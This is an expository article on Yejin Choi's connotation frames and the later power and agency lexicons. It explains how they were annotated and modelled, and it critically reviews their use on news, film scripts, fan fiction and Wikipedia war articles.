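# Yejin Choi's Connotation Frames and the Study of Implied Power and Agency

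## What a verb implies about the people involved: the 2016 connotation frames

A connotation frame is a set of labels for what a verb implies, beyond its literal meaning, about the people or things it links. The labels cover whose side the writer takes, who is harmed, and who ends up unhappy. "The firm violated the agreement" and "the firm left the agreement" could describe the same event, but "violated" also implies that the firm did wrong. In both sentences, the firm is the agent, the one who does what the verb describes (roughly its subject), and the agreement is the theme, the person or thing the action is done to (roughly its object).

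The term "frame" comes from the linguist Charles Fillmore, whose theory of frame semantics holds that people understand a word through the kind of situation it belongs to. FrameNet, a project that has catalogued more than 1,000 such situations, gives the example of cooking, where "fry" and "boil" make sense only to someone who knows about cooks, food, containers and heat.

Yejin Choi, a computer scientist now at Stanford University, studies how computers can handle meaning that people leave unstated. She co-wrote *Connotation Lexicon* (Feng, Kang and colleagues, 2013). A lexicon is a list of words with fixed labels or scores, and this one scored single words, with "sunshine" positive, "delay" negative and "gasoline" neutral.

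Two statistics matter for judging such work. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between annotators, the people who assign the labels. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. F1 measures how well a program predicts labels. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the cases the program marks that are correct) and recall (the share of the true cases it finds), and is often given as a percentage.

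### Nine labels for each verb

A single score per word works badly for verbs, because a verb often presents one participant favorably and the other unfavorably. Feng and colleagues had already encountered this problem with "cure", a positive word whose objects are mostly bad things such as diseases. *Connotation Frames* (Rashkin, Singh and Choi, 2015), which appeared first as a preprint and then at a 2016 conference, replaced the single score with four kinds of relation. Its running example is "x violated y".

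| Relation | What it records | In "x violated y" |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | How one party feels about another | The writer is against x and sympathetic to y; y dislikes x |
| Effect | Whether the event is good or bad for a participant | Something bad happened to y |
| Value | Whether the verb presupposes that a participant is worth something | y is valuable |
| Mental state | How a participant probably feels afterwards | y is distressed |

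Value is the least obvious of these. The reasoning is that nobody can violate something worthless, so a writer who uses "violate" implies that y has value.

A connotation frame has nine relations, each of which can be positive, negative or neutral. Three cover perspective: the writer's view of the agent, the writer's view of the theme, and the agent's view of the theme. Effect, value and mental state each have two, one for the agent and one for the theme. None covers authority or initiative, which Choi and other colleagues added in 2017.

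Two assumptions keep the number down. Rashkin and colleagues assume that readers adopt the view the writer implies, and that feelings between agent and theme are mutual. The second assumption draws on the psychologist Fritz Heider's work on balance in relationships, but it fits some verbs poorly. If x envies y, for example, y may have no feelings about x. They leave relaxing both assumptions to later work.

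Before collecting any labels, they looked for traces of these patterns in ordinary text. They counted how often words marked positive or negative in an existing sentiment lexicon appeared as the agent or theme of a few verbs. For "suffer", 94% of these words in the theme position were negative and 64% of those in the agent position were positive, which fits the idea that writers side with people who suffer. The other verbs give weaker support. For "guard", 76% of themes were positive but only 57% of agents, and for "uphold" the figures were 72% and 56%. The agent figures of 56% and 57% are hard to interpret without knowing how often positive words appear as agents of verbs in general.

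### How annotators labelled the verbs

Rashkin and colleagues took their verbs from an archive of the New York Times. They selected the 2,400 transitive verbs (verbs that take an object) that occur there more than 200 times, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label the 1,000 most frequent. They obtained labels for about 950, according to the University of Washington's *Connotation Frames* project page.

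In a pilot, workers had trouble judging a verb on its own, so the researchers put each verb into five generic sentences. Each sentence was a three-word combination of subject, verb and object that is common in a large collection of English books. Three workers answered questions about each sentence, such as how the agent probably feels about the event, which gave fifteen answers per verb for each question.

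The researchers then averaged the answers on a scale from −1 to 1. The label was positive if the average was above 0.25, negative if it was below −0.25, and neutral otherwise. A verb could therefore get a positive label even if most of its annotators answered "neutral". If a positive answer counts as 1 and a neutral one as 0, four positive answers and eleven neutral ones average 0.27.

The workers did not agree very well. Alpha averaged 0.25 across the questions, while social scientists commonly want at least 0.8 and discard data below about 0.67. Agreement between pairs of workers ranged from 52% on the effect on the theme to 80% on the theme's mental state. This "strict" count slightly overstates agreement, since workers who were unsure could answer "positive or neutral", which counted as a match for either "positive" or "neutral".

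Rashkin and colleagues also report much higher agreement, between 92 and 98%, when two workers count as disagreeing only if one answers positive and the other negative, so that positive and neutral count as agreement. This figure covers the seven labels other than value, for which the questions were yes or no. The researchers conclude that workers differ over how strong a connotation is but seldom over whether it is positive or negative.

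That conclusion is weaker than it seems, because negative labels are scarce and opposite answers would be rare even by chance. For the writer's view of the theme, 36.6% of verbs ended up positive and 4.6% negative. Two labels drawn at random from that mix would clash about 3% of the time, so chance alone would produce roughly 97% "agreement", slightly more than the workers' 95.6%. The comparison is rough, since the mix describes averaged labels rather than single answers, but it suggests that the figure is weak evidence of shared judgment here. For the effect on the theme, about 20% of labels are negative and random pairs would clash about a fifth of the time, but the workers clashed only 5% of the time. So people do seem to share a sense of whether a verb describes something good or bad happening to its object.

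Agreement can also be low for words other than verbs. When Feng and colleagues had workers rate single words from −5 to 5, the correlation between workers was only 0.28. Averaging over fifteen answers cancels some of the noise, so the final labels are more reliable than an alpha of 0.25 suggests. But they describe a typical reaction, which a given reader may well not share.

The final labels are mostly positive or neutral. Agents have positive value for 90% of the verbs. A rare exception is "contaminate", as in "his touch contaminated the food".

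### Predicting labels for new verbs

Rashkin and colleagues built two models to predict labels for verbs that no one had annotated. They split the annotated verbs at random into three sets of 300, for training, tuning and testing.

The simpler model starts from a word embedding, a list of 300 numbers that summarises which words a verb is grammatically linked to in a large body of text. Verbs used in similar ways get similar numbers. Nine separate classifiers, one per label, then learn weights that turn the 300 numbers into probabilities for positive, neutral and negative. Because the classifiers work independently, they can produce odd combinations, such as an event that harms the theme but leaves the theme happy.

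The second model, a factor graph, is meant to fix that. It is a network with nine nodes, one per label, and with "factors" that score how well the values of the nodes fit. Some factors tie each node to the output of its classifier, treating that output as evidence which other factors can outweigh. The rest tie labels to one another according to four consistency rules. The clearest rule is that a participant's mental state should match the effect of the event on them:

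S(x) = E(x)

Here E(x) is the effect on participant x and S(x) is x's mental state. The model does not impose this as a hard requirement. It scores each pairing with

ψ(E, S) = exp(θ · f(E, S))

where f is a list of nine entries, one for every possible pairing of effect and state, with a 1 for the pairing in question and 0 everywhere else. The model learns the weights θ from the training verbs, so a pairing that is common among them gets a high score. Agents and themes have their own weights. The probability of a complete frame is proportional to the product of all the scores. Since the network has no loops, an algorithm called belief propagation can work out the exact probability of each label by passing partial results along the links.

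For comparison, Rashkin and colleagues ran a nearest-neighbour method, which gives a verb the labels of the three training verbs with the most similar embeddings, and a graph method that spreads labels between similar verbs. These are the results on the test verbs, averaged over the nine labels:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading labels between similar verbs | 58.81 | 41.46 |
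| Three nearest neighbours | 63.71 | 47.30 |
| Separate classifiers | 67.93 | 53.17 |
| Factor graph with consistency rules | 68.26 | 53.50 |

The consistency rules raised each measure by only a third of a percentage point, or about nine more correct labels out of 2,700 (300 test verbs with nine labels each). Nearly all of the improvement over nearest neighbours came from the separate classifiers. The rules did somewhat better on the tuning set, where they raised F1 by about three points for the effect on the agent, but they changed neither score for four of the nine labels.

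One reason may be that the annotators' own labels often don't follow the rules. Another of the four rules equates a participant's value with the writer's view of them, but agents have positive value for 90% of verbs and a positive view from the writer for only 47%, so the two labels must differ for at least 43% of verbs. The rule S(x) = E(x), which equates a participant's mental state with the effect on them, does little better for themes. The effect is positive for 50% of verbs and the mental state for 13%, presumably because so many themes are things like agreements, which have no feelings. Rashkin and colleagues offered the rules as loose guidelines that should hold mostly where neither label is neutral, and a great many labels in this lexicon are neutral.

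The 68% accuracy also overstates performance. On the tuning set, a program that called every agent valuable would have been right 89% of the time, compared with 88% for either model. Always guessing the most common label yields a low F1, because F1 gives positive, neutral and negative labels equal weight however rare each one is, and 53.50 is a middling score. The models did best on the theme's mental state, with an F1 of about 73.

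### Reading slant in the news

The researchers applied the frames mainly to political news, in two analyses. In one, they took articles from 30 outlets that other organisations had classed as liberal or conservative, and looked at who appeared around "accuse", "attack" and "criticize". These verbs imply a negative view of the agent and sympathy for the theme. Barack Obama often appeared as the agent in right-leaning outlets, attacking or criticising others, but was more often the one under attack in left-leaning outlets.

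This is what one would expect of slanted coverage, but some names on the same lists do not fit. Left-leaning outlets also show Newt Gingrich, a Republican, under attack, which by the same logic would mean they are sympathetic to him. Word choice is also hard to separate from choice of story. A left-leaning outlet that covers more Republican speeches against Obama will put Obama after "attack" more often, even if it words each report as a conservative outlet would. Rashkin and colleagues assume that a sympathetic outlet would pick milder verbs for the same event, but did not compare reports of the same events.

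The larger analysis covered 70 million news articles, plus nearly 10 million from a second archive. Software extracted 1.2 billion distinct subject-verb-object records from the 70 million. The researchers took the records with Democrats or Republicans as the agent and averaged the predicted labels for the agent's view of the theme. Both parties' averages were positive for "business" and "constitution" and negative for "the allegations". Democrats' averages were higher for "unions" and "gun control", and Republicans' were higher for "the pipeline" and "budget cuts".

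Rashkin and colleagues did not check any of these results against an independent measure. The classification of the 30 outlets came from an outside source, but they used it to sort the articles, not to score the frames' predictions. For the two parties, the evidence is that the results look right to someone who follows American politics, on nouns that the researchers selected. A proper test would compare the scores with party platforms, for example, or with human readings of the same sentences, and would count the wrong predictions as well as the right ones. Park, Pan and Joo (2021) later collected human readings of news sentences for *Who Blames or Endorses Whom?*, in which people marked by hand which political figures or groups a sentence shows as positive or negative towards which others.

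A follow-up study of tweets did not fill the gap. In *Multilingual Connotation Frames*, Rashkin, Bell and colleagues (2017) extended the labels to ten more European languages by giving each foreign verb the frame of the English verb it most often translates. They applied the result to 1.2 million records from tweets written around the Brussels attacks of March 2016, and trained a model to forecast how sentiment towards well-known names would change. But the lexicon also supplied the sentiment scores the model had to forecast, so a good forecast shows that the scores are predictable, but not whether they are accurate. Most scores were positive, which they attribute to people's reluctance to phrase things harshly. The lexicon may be part of the cause, since its positive labels for the writer's view of the agent outnumber negative ones by about six to one.

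Both studies also share a limitation that the 2016 paper acknowledges. It aims to capture the "general connotation of the predicate considered out of context", and leaves context to future work, which other researchers have since attempted. A verb therefore keeps the same frame wherever it appears. The frame for "attack" portrays doctors who attack a tumour as negatively as a politician who attacks a rival, and portrays the tumour sympathetically. The problem arose in the Twitter study, whose chart of daily scores carries a note about a news story in which Clinton was "killing" mines.

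## Power and agency labels, and what they showed in 772 film scripts

The nine labels of the 2016 frames cover sympathy, harm and feeling, but not who is in charge. Maarten Sap, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, worked with Choi, Rashkin and two other colleagues to add two labels, power and agency. They used these to compare how film scripts portray women and men, and published the work as *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films* (Sap, Prasetio and colleagues, 2017).

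The power label records whether a verb implies that the agent has authority over the theme, that the theme has authority over the agent, or neither. In "He implored the tribunal to show mercy", the theme, the tribunal, has more power because it is free to refuse. In "He demanded that the tribunal show mercy", the agent has more power.

Agency describes the agent alone. It is high if the verb implies that the agent is decisive and drives their own story, and low if it implies the opposite. "The princess waited for her prince" gives the princess low agency, even if she outranks the prince, because waiting does nothing to move her story along.

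Sap and colleagues illustrate both labels with a scene from *Sherlock Holmes* (2009) in which two men corner a woman called Irene, but she gains the advantage over them.

| Action in the scene | Agency of the agent | Power |
|---|---|---|
| A man "beckons" Irene forward | High | The man over Irene |
| Irene "slices" upwards with a knife | High | No label |
| The man "obeys" | Low | No label |
| Irene "frisks" him | High | Irene over the man |

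"Slices" and "obeys" have no power label here, presumably because neither has a person as its theme in the script. Irene is clearly in charge when, knife in hand, she signals to the man to be quiet. But the annotators judged verbs without a scene around them, so the label for "signal," which is equal power, doesn't reflect this.

The power and agency labels overlap. Sap and colleagues use the word "powerful" in their definition of agency, and film characters with many high-agency verbs also tend to have many verbs that favour the agent's power (a correlation of 0.41, after allowing for how much text each character has). They consider the overlap mild enough to keep the labels separate.

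### Three annotators per verb

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled about 1,700 transitive verbs for power and 2,000 for agency. They saw placeholders instead of names, as in "X rescued Y", so that a character's gender could not sway them. For power, they chose among three answers, each with an example in the instructions: X has more authority ("X vetoes Y"), Y has more ("X idolizes Y"), or the two have similar authority ("X loves Y").

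Three workers judged each verb, while the 2016 labels used fifteen answers per question. A single careless or unusual answer therefore affects the power and agency labels much more.

| Measure | Power | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Pairs of workers giving the same answer | 56% | 51% |
| Pairs not giving opposite answers | 96% | 94% |

The last row uses the same lenient measure that Rashkin and colleagues used in 2016. Like them, Sap and colleagues take it to show that workers rarely disagreed strongly. They think the alphas are low because it is hard to tell a neutral verb from a mildly loaded one, and because the labels are skewed. About 73% of verbs give the agent power and 78% imply high agency. In each case, the remaining verbs divide almost evenly between the other two labels.

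By the same rough comparison as before, lenient agreement beats chance more clearly here than it did for some of the 2016 labels. Random pairs of answers would be opposites about 20% of the time for power and 17% for agency, but the workers gave opposite answers only 4% and 6% of the time. Random pairs would match exactly 57% of the time for power and 63% for agency, at least as often as the workers' answers did.

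So the workers could tell "dominate" from "honour", but often disagreed about whether a milder verb implied anything. A single label is therefore weak evidence, especially where workers were choosing between "neutral" and "high". The "high agency" label also does little to distinguish a particular verb, since nearly four in five verbs have it. Averaging over thousands of verbs removes much of the random error, but not any bias the workers shared.

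### Women and men in the scripts

Sap and colleagues took their 772 scripts from a collection of 1,276 that Gorinski and Lapata (2015) gathered from websites for *Movie Script Summarization as Graph-based Scene Extraction*. The full collection runs from 1909 to 2013, so Sap and colleagues use "modern" loosely in their title. Many of the scripts may also differ from the finished films. Khan, Griffiths and colleagues (2026) wanted only final versions for *You Talkin' to Me?*, a study of film dialogue, and found just 38 on one of the main sites that Gorinski and Lapata had used.

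A script separates narration, which describes what characters do, from dialogue. Software identified about 21,000 characters and assigned each a gender by checking the first three pieces of narration about them against a list of names and words such as "actress" or "duke". It classified 34.6% of the characters as women. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that gender lies on a spectrum and that a male-female split is simplistic, but say their data did not allow for more.

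*Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films* does not report how often the software identified characters' gender correctly. Martinez, Somandepalli and Narayanan (2022) tested a similar method for *Boys don't cry (or kiss or dance)*, a study of actions in film scripts. The method's female and male labels were right 91% of the time, but it found only about two-thirds of the women and men in a hand-checked sample.

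To compare the portrayals, Sap and colleagues used logistic regression, which here estimates how the chance that a character is female varies with their scores:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + βs + γw

In this formula, p is the probability that the character is female, s is a score such as the character's use of high-agency verbs, measured in standard deviations, and w is the number of words, which allows for men's larger parts. For high-agency verbs in narration, the coefficient β is −0.951, so one standard deviation more of these verbs multiplies the odds that the character is female by e^(−0.951), or about 0.39. A 35% chance of being female, for example, would fall to about 17%.

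The table gives the multipliers for all four scores. Values below 1 point towards men and values above 1 towards women.

| Score | Narration | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| High-agency verbs | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Low-agency verbs | 1.32 | 2.63 |
| Verbs that favour the agent's power | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Verbs that favour the theme's power | Not significant | 1.27 |

In narration, men are more often the agents of verbs that imply authority or initiative, and women of verbs that imply passivity. But women were not significantly more likely than men to be the agents of verbs such as "honour", which imply deference by placing the other party above the agent. Sap and colleagues also suggest that women in these scripts contribute more to a film's look than to its plot, but the more frequent use of verbs like "wait" for women does not establish that.

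The multipliers probably exaggerate the differences, so the direction of the results is more trustworthy than their size. The scores appear to be counts, and characters with longer parts have more verbs of every kind, so one standard deviation more high-agency verbs at a fixed word count is an unusually large step. The same method gives a multiplier of about 23 for all the function words (pronouns, prepositions and the like) in a character's dialogue, and women's and men's speech can hardly differ by that much.

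Dialogue scores also differ from narration scores because they count the verbs a character speaks, no matter who performs the action. A woman who says "he destroyed everything" raises her own high-agency score, even though he is the one who acted.

Sap and colleagues compared these scores with other features of speech. Female characters hedged more ("Maybe I am wrong"), and male characters gave more commands ("Bring me my horse"). Female characters also said "I" and "you" more often, while male characters said "we" and "they" more often. Earlier research had linked "I" to lower status and "we" to higher status. Sap and colleagues present this match with known patterns as confirmation that the new labels work.

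The evidence for the labels is stronger for agency than for power. Characters who use more high-agency verbs also give more commands (a correlation of 0.27), and those who use more low-agency verbs hedge more (0.25). Verbs that favour the agent's power have no significant correlation with commands, where one would most expect authority to appear. The argument is also somewhat circular, since it uses the labels to show a gender bias and the expected bias to validate the labels.

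The gender differences remained when Sap and colleagues controlled for genre and for individual films. Rashkin said in the University of Washington's *New tool quantifies power imbalance between female and male characters* (2017) that they also remained when women had a significant role in making the film. Results can be mixed within a single film. In *Black Swan*, a film about a ballerina, the dialogue gives women more agency, but the narration gives men more power and agency. The team published scores for individual films on the University of Washington's *Power and Agency in films* page. Choi hoped writers would use the tool to diagnose their own scripts, and she later worked on rewriting film sentences automatically.

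Later studies reach similar conclusions, though not all add much. Martinez and colleagues conclude from 912 scripts that men have more agency, largely because male agents outnumber female ones by 479,136 to 227,196. But films have more men in them. Leaving aside characters of neutral or unknown gender, women make up 32% of the agents in their data and 34% of the themes, a small difference.

Stuhler (2024) avoids this problem in *The gender agency gap in fiction writing (1850 to 2010)* by looking only at relationships between a man and a woman, in 87,531 works of fiction. On average, men carry out 53.6% of the actions between the two. Stuhler's main measure uses grammar to count whoever performs an action as its agent, but weighting the verbs by how much agency they imply gave very similar results. So there is good evidence of a modest gap outside film and without this lexicon.

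### Comparison with the Bechdel test

A film passes the Bechdel test if it has two named women who talk to each other about something other than a man. The test, from a 1985 comic strip by Alison Bechdel, measures whether women are present and interact, not how the script portrays them. Sap and colleagues found ratings for 324 of their films in an online database, and 42% of those failed.

They then ran a regression to see which features of a film go with passing. It included average power and agency scores for each gender, along with how many women and men there were and how much they spoke. Four features of the female characters were significant:

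| Feature of the female characters | Coefficient | Goes with |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | 10.02 | Passing |
| High-agency verbs in dialogue | −9.65 | Failing |
| Verbs that favour the agent's power, in dialogue | 2.05 | Passing |
| Verbs that favour the agent's power, in narration | −1.19 | Failing |

Unsurprisingly, films in which women speak more tend to pass. But other things being equal, films whose women speak with high agency pass much less often, which surprised Sap and colleagues. They suggest that such films may mostly show women in male-dominated settings, where a forceful woman has no other woman to talk to. For the last row, they similarly suggest that few films have enough powerful women for two of them to meet. They did not test either idea, for example by counting the women in each scene.

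Khan and colleagues did not measure agency, so their data fit the explanation but do not test it. Even in scenes with at least as many female speakers as male ones, 44.6% of the lines went from a woman to a man and only 12.7% from one woman to another. Some of that imbalance arises because a scene between one woman and one man meets the condition, and the woman in it can only speak to the man.

The two largest coefficients may also be partly a statistical artefact, though this is an inference from the published numbers that Sap and colleagues do not discuss. Most verbs in the lexicon imply high agency, so if the agency score depends on the number of such verbs, it will rise almost automatically as women speak more. The regression then has to separate the effects of two features that nearly always rise and fall together, using only the few films where they diverge. In such cases, the estimated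 coefficients often become very large and take opposite signs.

The numbers have that look. Taken alone, a coefficient of 10.02 would multiply the odds of passing by about 22,000 for each unit of the feature, and −9.65 would divide them by about 15,500. If both features rose by one unit together, the effects would almost cancel:

10.02 − 9.65 = 0.37, and e^0.37 ≈ 1.4

The units may also be part of the reason. Averages for whole films vary less than scores for single characters, so one unit could be a very large change in a film's average.

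*Confounding and collinearity in regression analysis* (Johnston, Jones and Manley, 2017) shows how far off such estimates can be. In its simulated voting data, two related features were each associated with more Labour votes when analysed alone. When both were included in one regression, their coefficients were −19.4 and 23.1. The comparison is imperfect because those estimates were not statistically significant, whereas Sap and colleagues report both of theirs as significant at the 0.001 level.

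However, a coefficient can be statistically significant and still change sign when another variable is added. Johnston and colleagues also analysed real results for UKIP, a right-wing populist party in Britain. They found that areas with more deprived households gave it more votes when they looked at deprivation alone, but fewer once they added education levels. Both results were highly significant. Something similar could have happened with the films. A model that used the share of women's verbs that are high-agency, instead of the amount, would show how much of the −9.65 remains.

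Sap and colleagues don't need this regression to make their broader point that the Bechdel test and their labels measure different things. *Sherlock Holmes*, for example, fails the test even though Irene disarms and robs a man in the film.

### The princesses in Frozen and Cinderella

Sap and colleagues turned to Disney for the opposite case, films that pass the test with a passive heroine. Their collection did not include the scripts of *Frozen* (2013) or *Cinderella* (1950), so they scored the films' Wikipedia plot summaries. Elsa, the princess with magical powers in *Frozen*, scored high in both power and agency. Her sister Anna scored much lower, and Sap told the University of Washington that Anna's power was as low as that of Cinderella, whose film is more than 60 years older.

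This illustrates the labels, but it is weak evidence about the films, because it covers only three characters and Wikipedia's editors chose the verbs, not the screenwriters. Sap and colleagues note that plot summaries favour active verbs, which is why even Cinderella has few low-agency ones. Anna's low agency is also odd, since she spends much of the film on her own quest. Sap explained that she keeps failing to rescue her sister and often needs a man's help, but a lexicon of verbs measures neither directly.

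Female characters in animated films also increasingly share scenes with one another, unlike the comparatively isolated heroines of *Cinderella* and *Sleeping Beauty*. Bamman, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found this by tracking who appears on screen in 224 animated films for *Measuring Gender Representation in Animated Films*.

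## Scoring people in other texts, and how accurate the scores are

Other researchers have since applied the verb labels to news articles, fan fiction, Reddit posts and Wikipedia. This requires entity scores, which are numbers for how much power, agency or sympathy a text gives a person or group. Antoniak, Field and colleagues (2023), including Sap, presented *Riveter*, a software package that computes these scores.

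### How verb labels become a score

Riveter works through a text in five steps:

1. It parses the grammar of each sentence.
2. It finds the people and groups, and links their names to the pronouns that refer to them.
3. It extracts triples of agent, verb and theme, such as "Emily, educate, Paul".
4. It looks up each verb in the lexicon and converts the label to +1, 0 or −1.
5. It combines the numbers for each person or group.

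For power, a verb that favours the agent gives the agent +1 and the theme −1. A verb that favours the theme does the reverse, and a verb that implies equal power gives both 0. Agency labels affect only the agent. This is how the power scores work out for an invented story of three sentences:

| Sentence | Who the verb favours | Paul | Emily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily educated Paul. | Agent | −1 | +1 |
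| He needed her. | Theme | −1 | +1 |
| He defeated her at chess. | Agent | +1 | −1 |
| Total | | −1 | +1 |
| Average | | −0.33 | +0.33 |

Paul is the agent of two of the three verbs but still gets a lower power score, because "need" assigns more power to the theme. The scores also don't account for what is at stake, so losing at chess lowers Emily's score as much as losing a war would.

Accounts differ on whether Riveter's final score is a total or an average. The function that returns the scores has "totals" in its name, and Neugarten (2025) calls them totals in *Using Riveter to map gendered power dynamics in Hades/Persephone fan fiction*. Xia and Gomez-Zara (2026) call them averages in *Framing War Across Languages*, a study of Wikipedia.

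The published scores appear to be averages. A total of +1s and −1s would be a whole number, but in a short example story from Antoniak and colleagues, in which Paul thanks Emily, Paul scores 0.07 and Emily 0.25. In Neugarten's results, "Proserpina", a name with 47 mentions, has a higher agency score than Hades, who has 4,675, which would be very unlikely if the scores were totals.

The difference between totals and averages matters because totals grow with the size of a character's part. Xi and Singh (2023), in *The Blame Game*, a study of Reddit posts about personal conflicts, also divide totals by the number of triples, for this reason or a similar one. But averages are erratic for minor characters, since someone with a single scored verb can only get −1, 0 or 1.

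Mistakes in the early steps carry through to the scores. In *Contextual Affective Analysis*, Field, Bhat and Tsvetkov (2019) used similar software on news coverage of the #MeToo movement. When they checked ten articles by hand, they found 28 people and institutions with at least three mentions each, but the software found four. Negation also causes errors, because a simple lookup treats "did not defeat" like "defeated". Xi and Singh's software marks negated verbs to distinguish them.

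As an early check, Antoniak and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, write 85 stories about pairs of characters with unequal power. The more powerful characters had an average power score of 0.265, and the less powerful ones 0.036. But these stories are an easy test, because a model told to write about an unequal pair is likely to make the inequality obvious, while a journalist or novelist may only hint at it. The averages also don't show how many of the stories gave the more powerful character the higher score.

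### When the sentence changes what a verb implies

Field and colleagues tried to account for context, which both lexicons ignore. They illustrated the problem with two sentences that annotators saw for the 2016 frames, "The hero deserves appellation" and "The boy deserves punishment". The annotators thought the writer viewed the hero positively and the boy negatively, but "deserve" has only one label.

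Field and colleagues reexamined the individual answers about the writer's view. Alpha was 0.28 for the agent and 0.20 for the theme when they pooled all the sentences for a verb, and rose to 0.40 and 0.34 when they compared only answers about the same sentence. So some of the disagreement behind the 2016 labels came from differences between the sentences, but agreement was still low when the sentence was the same.

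Their solution uses ELMo, an early language model that represents each occurrence of a word as a list of 1,024 numbers that depend on the sentence around it. "Push" therefore gets different numbers in "She pushed him away" and in a sentence about pushing society to change.

For each verb in the lexicon, Field and colleagues averaged these numbers over all its occurrences in their articles, then trained a classifier to predict the verb's label from the average. Next, they gave the classifier the numbers for single occurrences, so that it could label the same verb differently in different sentences. It could also label verbs that the lexicons lack, which was important because the lexicons contained fewer than 30% of the verbs in the articles. A person's power score is then an average:

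Power(E) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Here n is the number of times person E is the agent or theme of a verb. Each s is the verb's power label (+1, 0 or −1), with its sign reversed if E is the theme.

They applied the method to 27,602 articles that mentioned #MeToo, from 1,576 outlets. The coverage was sympathetic to women who reported harassment but portrayed them as having little power. Four of the five lowest power scores belonged to women who had accused men of sexual misconduct, including the actress Uma Thurman. Eric Schneiderman, a politician who was himself accused of sexual misconduct, had one of the highest scores.

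Field and colleagues tested whether taking account of context made the scores for the writer's view more accurate, using the separate sentences from 2016. Labelling each sentence on its own, instead of giving each verb one label, raised F1 slightly, from 51.4 to 52.8% for the agent and from 41.1 to 44.4% for the theme. The same test is impossible for power and agency, because the annotators who labelled them saw no real sentences.

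They compared the power scores with human rankings. Two annotators read 30 articles that mention Aziz Ansari, a comedian whom a woman had accused of sexual misconduct, and ranked the people and institutions in them by power after every five articles. They then measured how often each method put a pair of these people or institutions in the same order as the annotators did.

| Method | Pairs right, out of 49 | Accuracy (%) |
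|---|---|---|
| Original lexicon | 28 | 57.1 |
| Counting mentions | 29 | 59.1 |
| Contextual method | 35 | 71.4 |
| Better of the two annotators | 41 | 83.7 |

The original lexicon did little better than guessing, which would get about half the pairs right, and slightly worse than assuming that whoever gets more mentions has more power. The contextual method did clearly better. But there were only 49 pairs, the same names recur in them, and Field and colleagues had already dropped the cases on which the annotators differed most. On a larger set of 73 pairs, which included names with fewer verbs from the lexicon, the contextual method's accuracy fell to 63%, compared with 53% for counting mentions.

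It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from context, because the contextual method scores many more verbs than the lexicon, including verbs without an object, which the power lexicon leaves out. Field and colleagues take the better results as a sign that such verbs carry information about power. To isolate the effect of context, they would need to compare the contextual method with one that covers the same verbs but gives each a fixed label.

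### Checks by human readers

Neugarten ran Riveter on 745 pieces of fan fiction about Hades and Persephone, totaling nearly 1.5 million words. In many versions of the Greek myth, Hades, the god of the underworld, abducts Persephone. Hades scored higher than Persephone for both power and agency, at least under her usual name, and male characters in general scored higher than female ones. However, the differences between Hades and Persephone were small, and their scores came largely from the same verbs.

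Neugarten then manually checked Riveter's scores for one 551-word story and judged 57% of the power scores and 89% of the agency scores correct. Neugarten had deliberately chosen a difficult story, which never names its two characters and presents their struggle through a metaphor of cocoons and butterflies.

In one failure, Riveter scored the sentence "He shakes his head", which is about Hades, as if he had shaken another person. It treated "he" as the agent and "his head" as the theme, so it gave the first a point for power and took a point from the second. But it had also linked "his head" to "he", so Hades received both scores and they cancelled out. His total stays the same, but his average moves towards zero because it includes two meaningless scores.

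A single story can reveal kinds of error but provides almost no evidence of how common they are. This one is short, so it yields few scores, and only one person judged them. It is also unusually difficult, so it cannot represent even fan fiction. The percentages leave out whatever Riveter failed to score, such as the butterfly metaphor and some uses of "say". Agency scores are also more likely than power scores to be correct by default, because most verbs in the lexicon imply high agency and most main characters do act on purpose.

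In a broader check, Xia and Gomez-Zara drew 50 triples at random from English Wikipedia articles about battles, and three people judged each one in its original passage. The lexicon matched their combined judgment 68% of the time for power and 64% for agency. For articles machine-translated from Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, the figures ranged from 66% to 78%, with no significant differences between languages. Agreement was much lower for sentiment. In English, it was 29% for the writer's view of the agent and 37% for the writer's view of the theme.

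Most of the English errors came from the lexicon's labels rather than from extracting the triples. Riveter got the agent wrong in four of the 50 triples and the theme wrong in three, while the lexicon's power labels differed from the judges' in 16.

Even the lexicon's 68% agreement with the judges may be lower than a program would get by always giving the most common answer. All three judges agreed about power on 72% of the English triples, but alpha was only 0.17. High agreement with a low alpha usually means that nearly all the answers fall into one category, in this case probably that the agent has more power.

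### Slanted accounts or lost battles?

Xia and Gomez-Zara's main study tests whether Wikipedia's language editions favour their own side in accounts of wars. It averages over many verbs, so random errors in single labels matter less. The study covers 16,058 articles in 20 languages on 2,542 battles from 158 wars since 1900. It leaves out wars in which the opposing sides shared an official language, because the edition in that language would have no clear side.

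The lexicons are in English, so Google Translate translated the articles in other languages into English. It also translated the English articles into Spanish and back, so that translation alone would not make them differ from the rest. A second translation service gave consistent results, although both services could miss the same nuances.

For each battle, Xia and Gomez-Zara averaged the scores of everyone and everything on the edition's own side, such as commanders, military units and cities, and did the same for the enemy. The difference between the two averages is the gap:

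gap = own side's score − enemy's score

Seven of the 20 editions had a significant gap on at least one measure.

| Edition | How it portrays its own side, compared with the enemy |
|---|---|
| Russian | More power, more agency, more positive sentiment |
| Japanese, Hebrew | More power, more agency |
| English | More agency |
| Arabic, Ukrainian, Vietnamese | Less power, less agency |

Across the 20 editions, these gaps rise with the share of battles that an edition's side won, with a rank correlation of 0.95 for the power gap and 0.92 for the agency gap. The Japanese side won 61% of its battles, for example, while the Arabic and Vietnamese sides won 31% and 32%. Winners capture towns and defeat armies, so even a fair account will use verbs that give them power. The gaps could therefore reflect what happened in the wars, without any slant in the telling.

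Field and colleagues faced a similar problem in news coverage of #MeToo, since a politician might be portrayed worse because outlets were biased or because he had behaved worse. They compared how different outlets portrayed the same man, which at least held his conduct constant.

Xia and Gomez-Zara instead used a regression on individual articles. It controls for whether the edition's side won, lost or did neither, and for features of the editing such as the number of editors. The power gap is 0.114 higher for a win than for a draw and 0.166 lower for a loss than for a draw, so wins and losses differ by 0.28.

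The editions still differ after this adjustment, some by more than that. Compared with English articles about battles with the same result, the power gap is 0.336 higher in Japanese, 0.263 higher in Hebrew and 0.178 higher in Russian. It is 0.262 lower in Arabic and 0.403 lower in Vietnamese.

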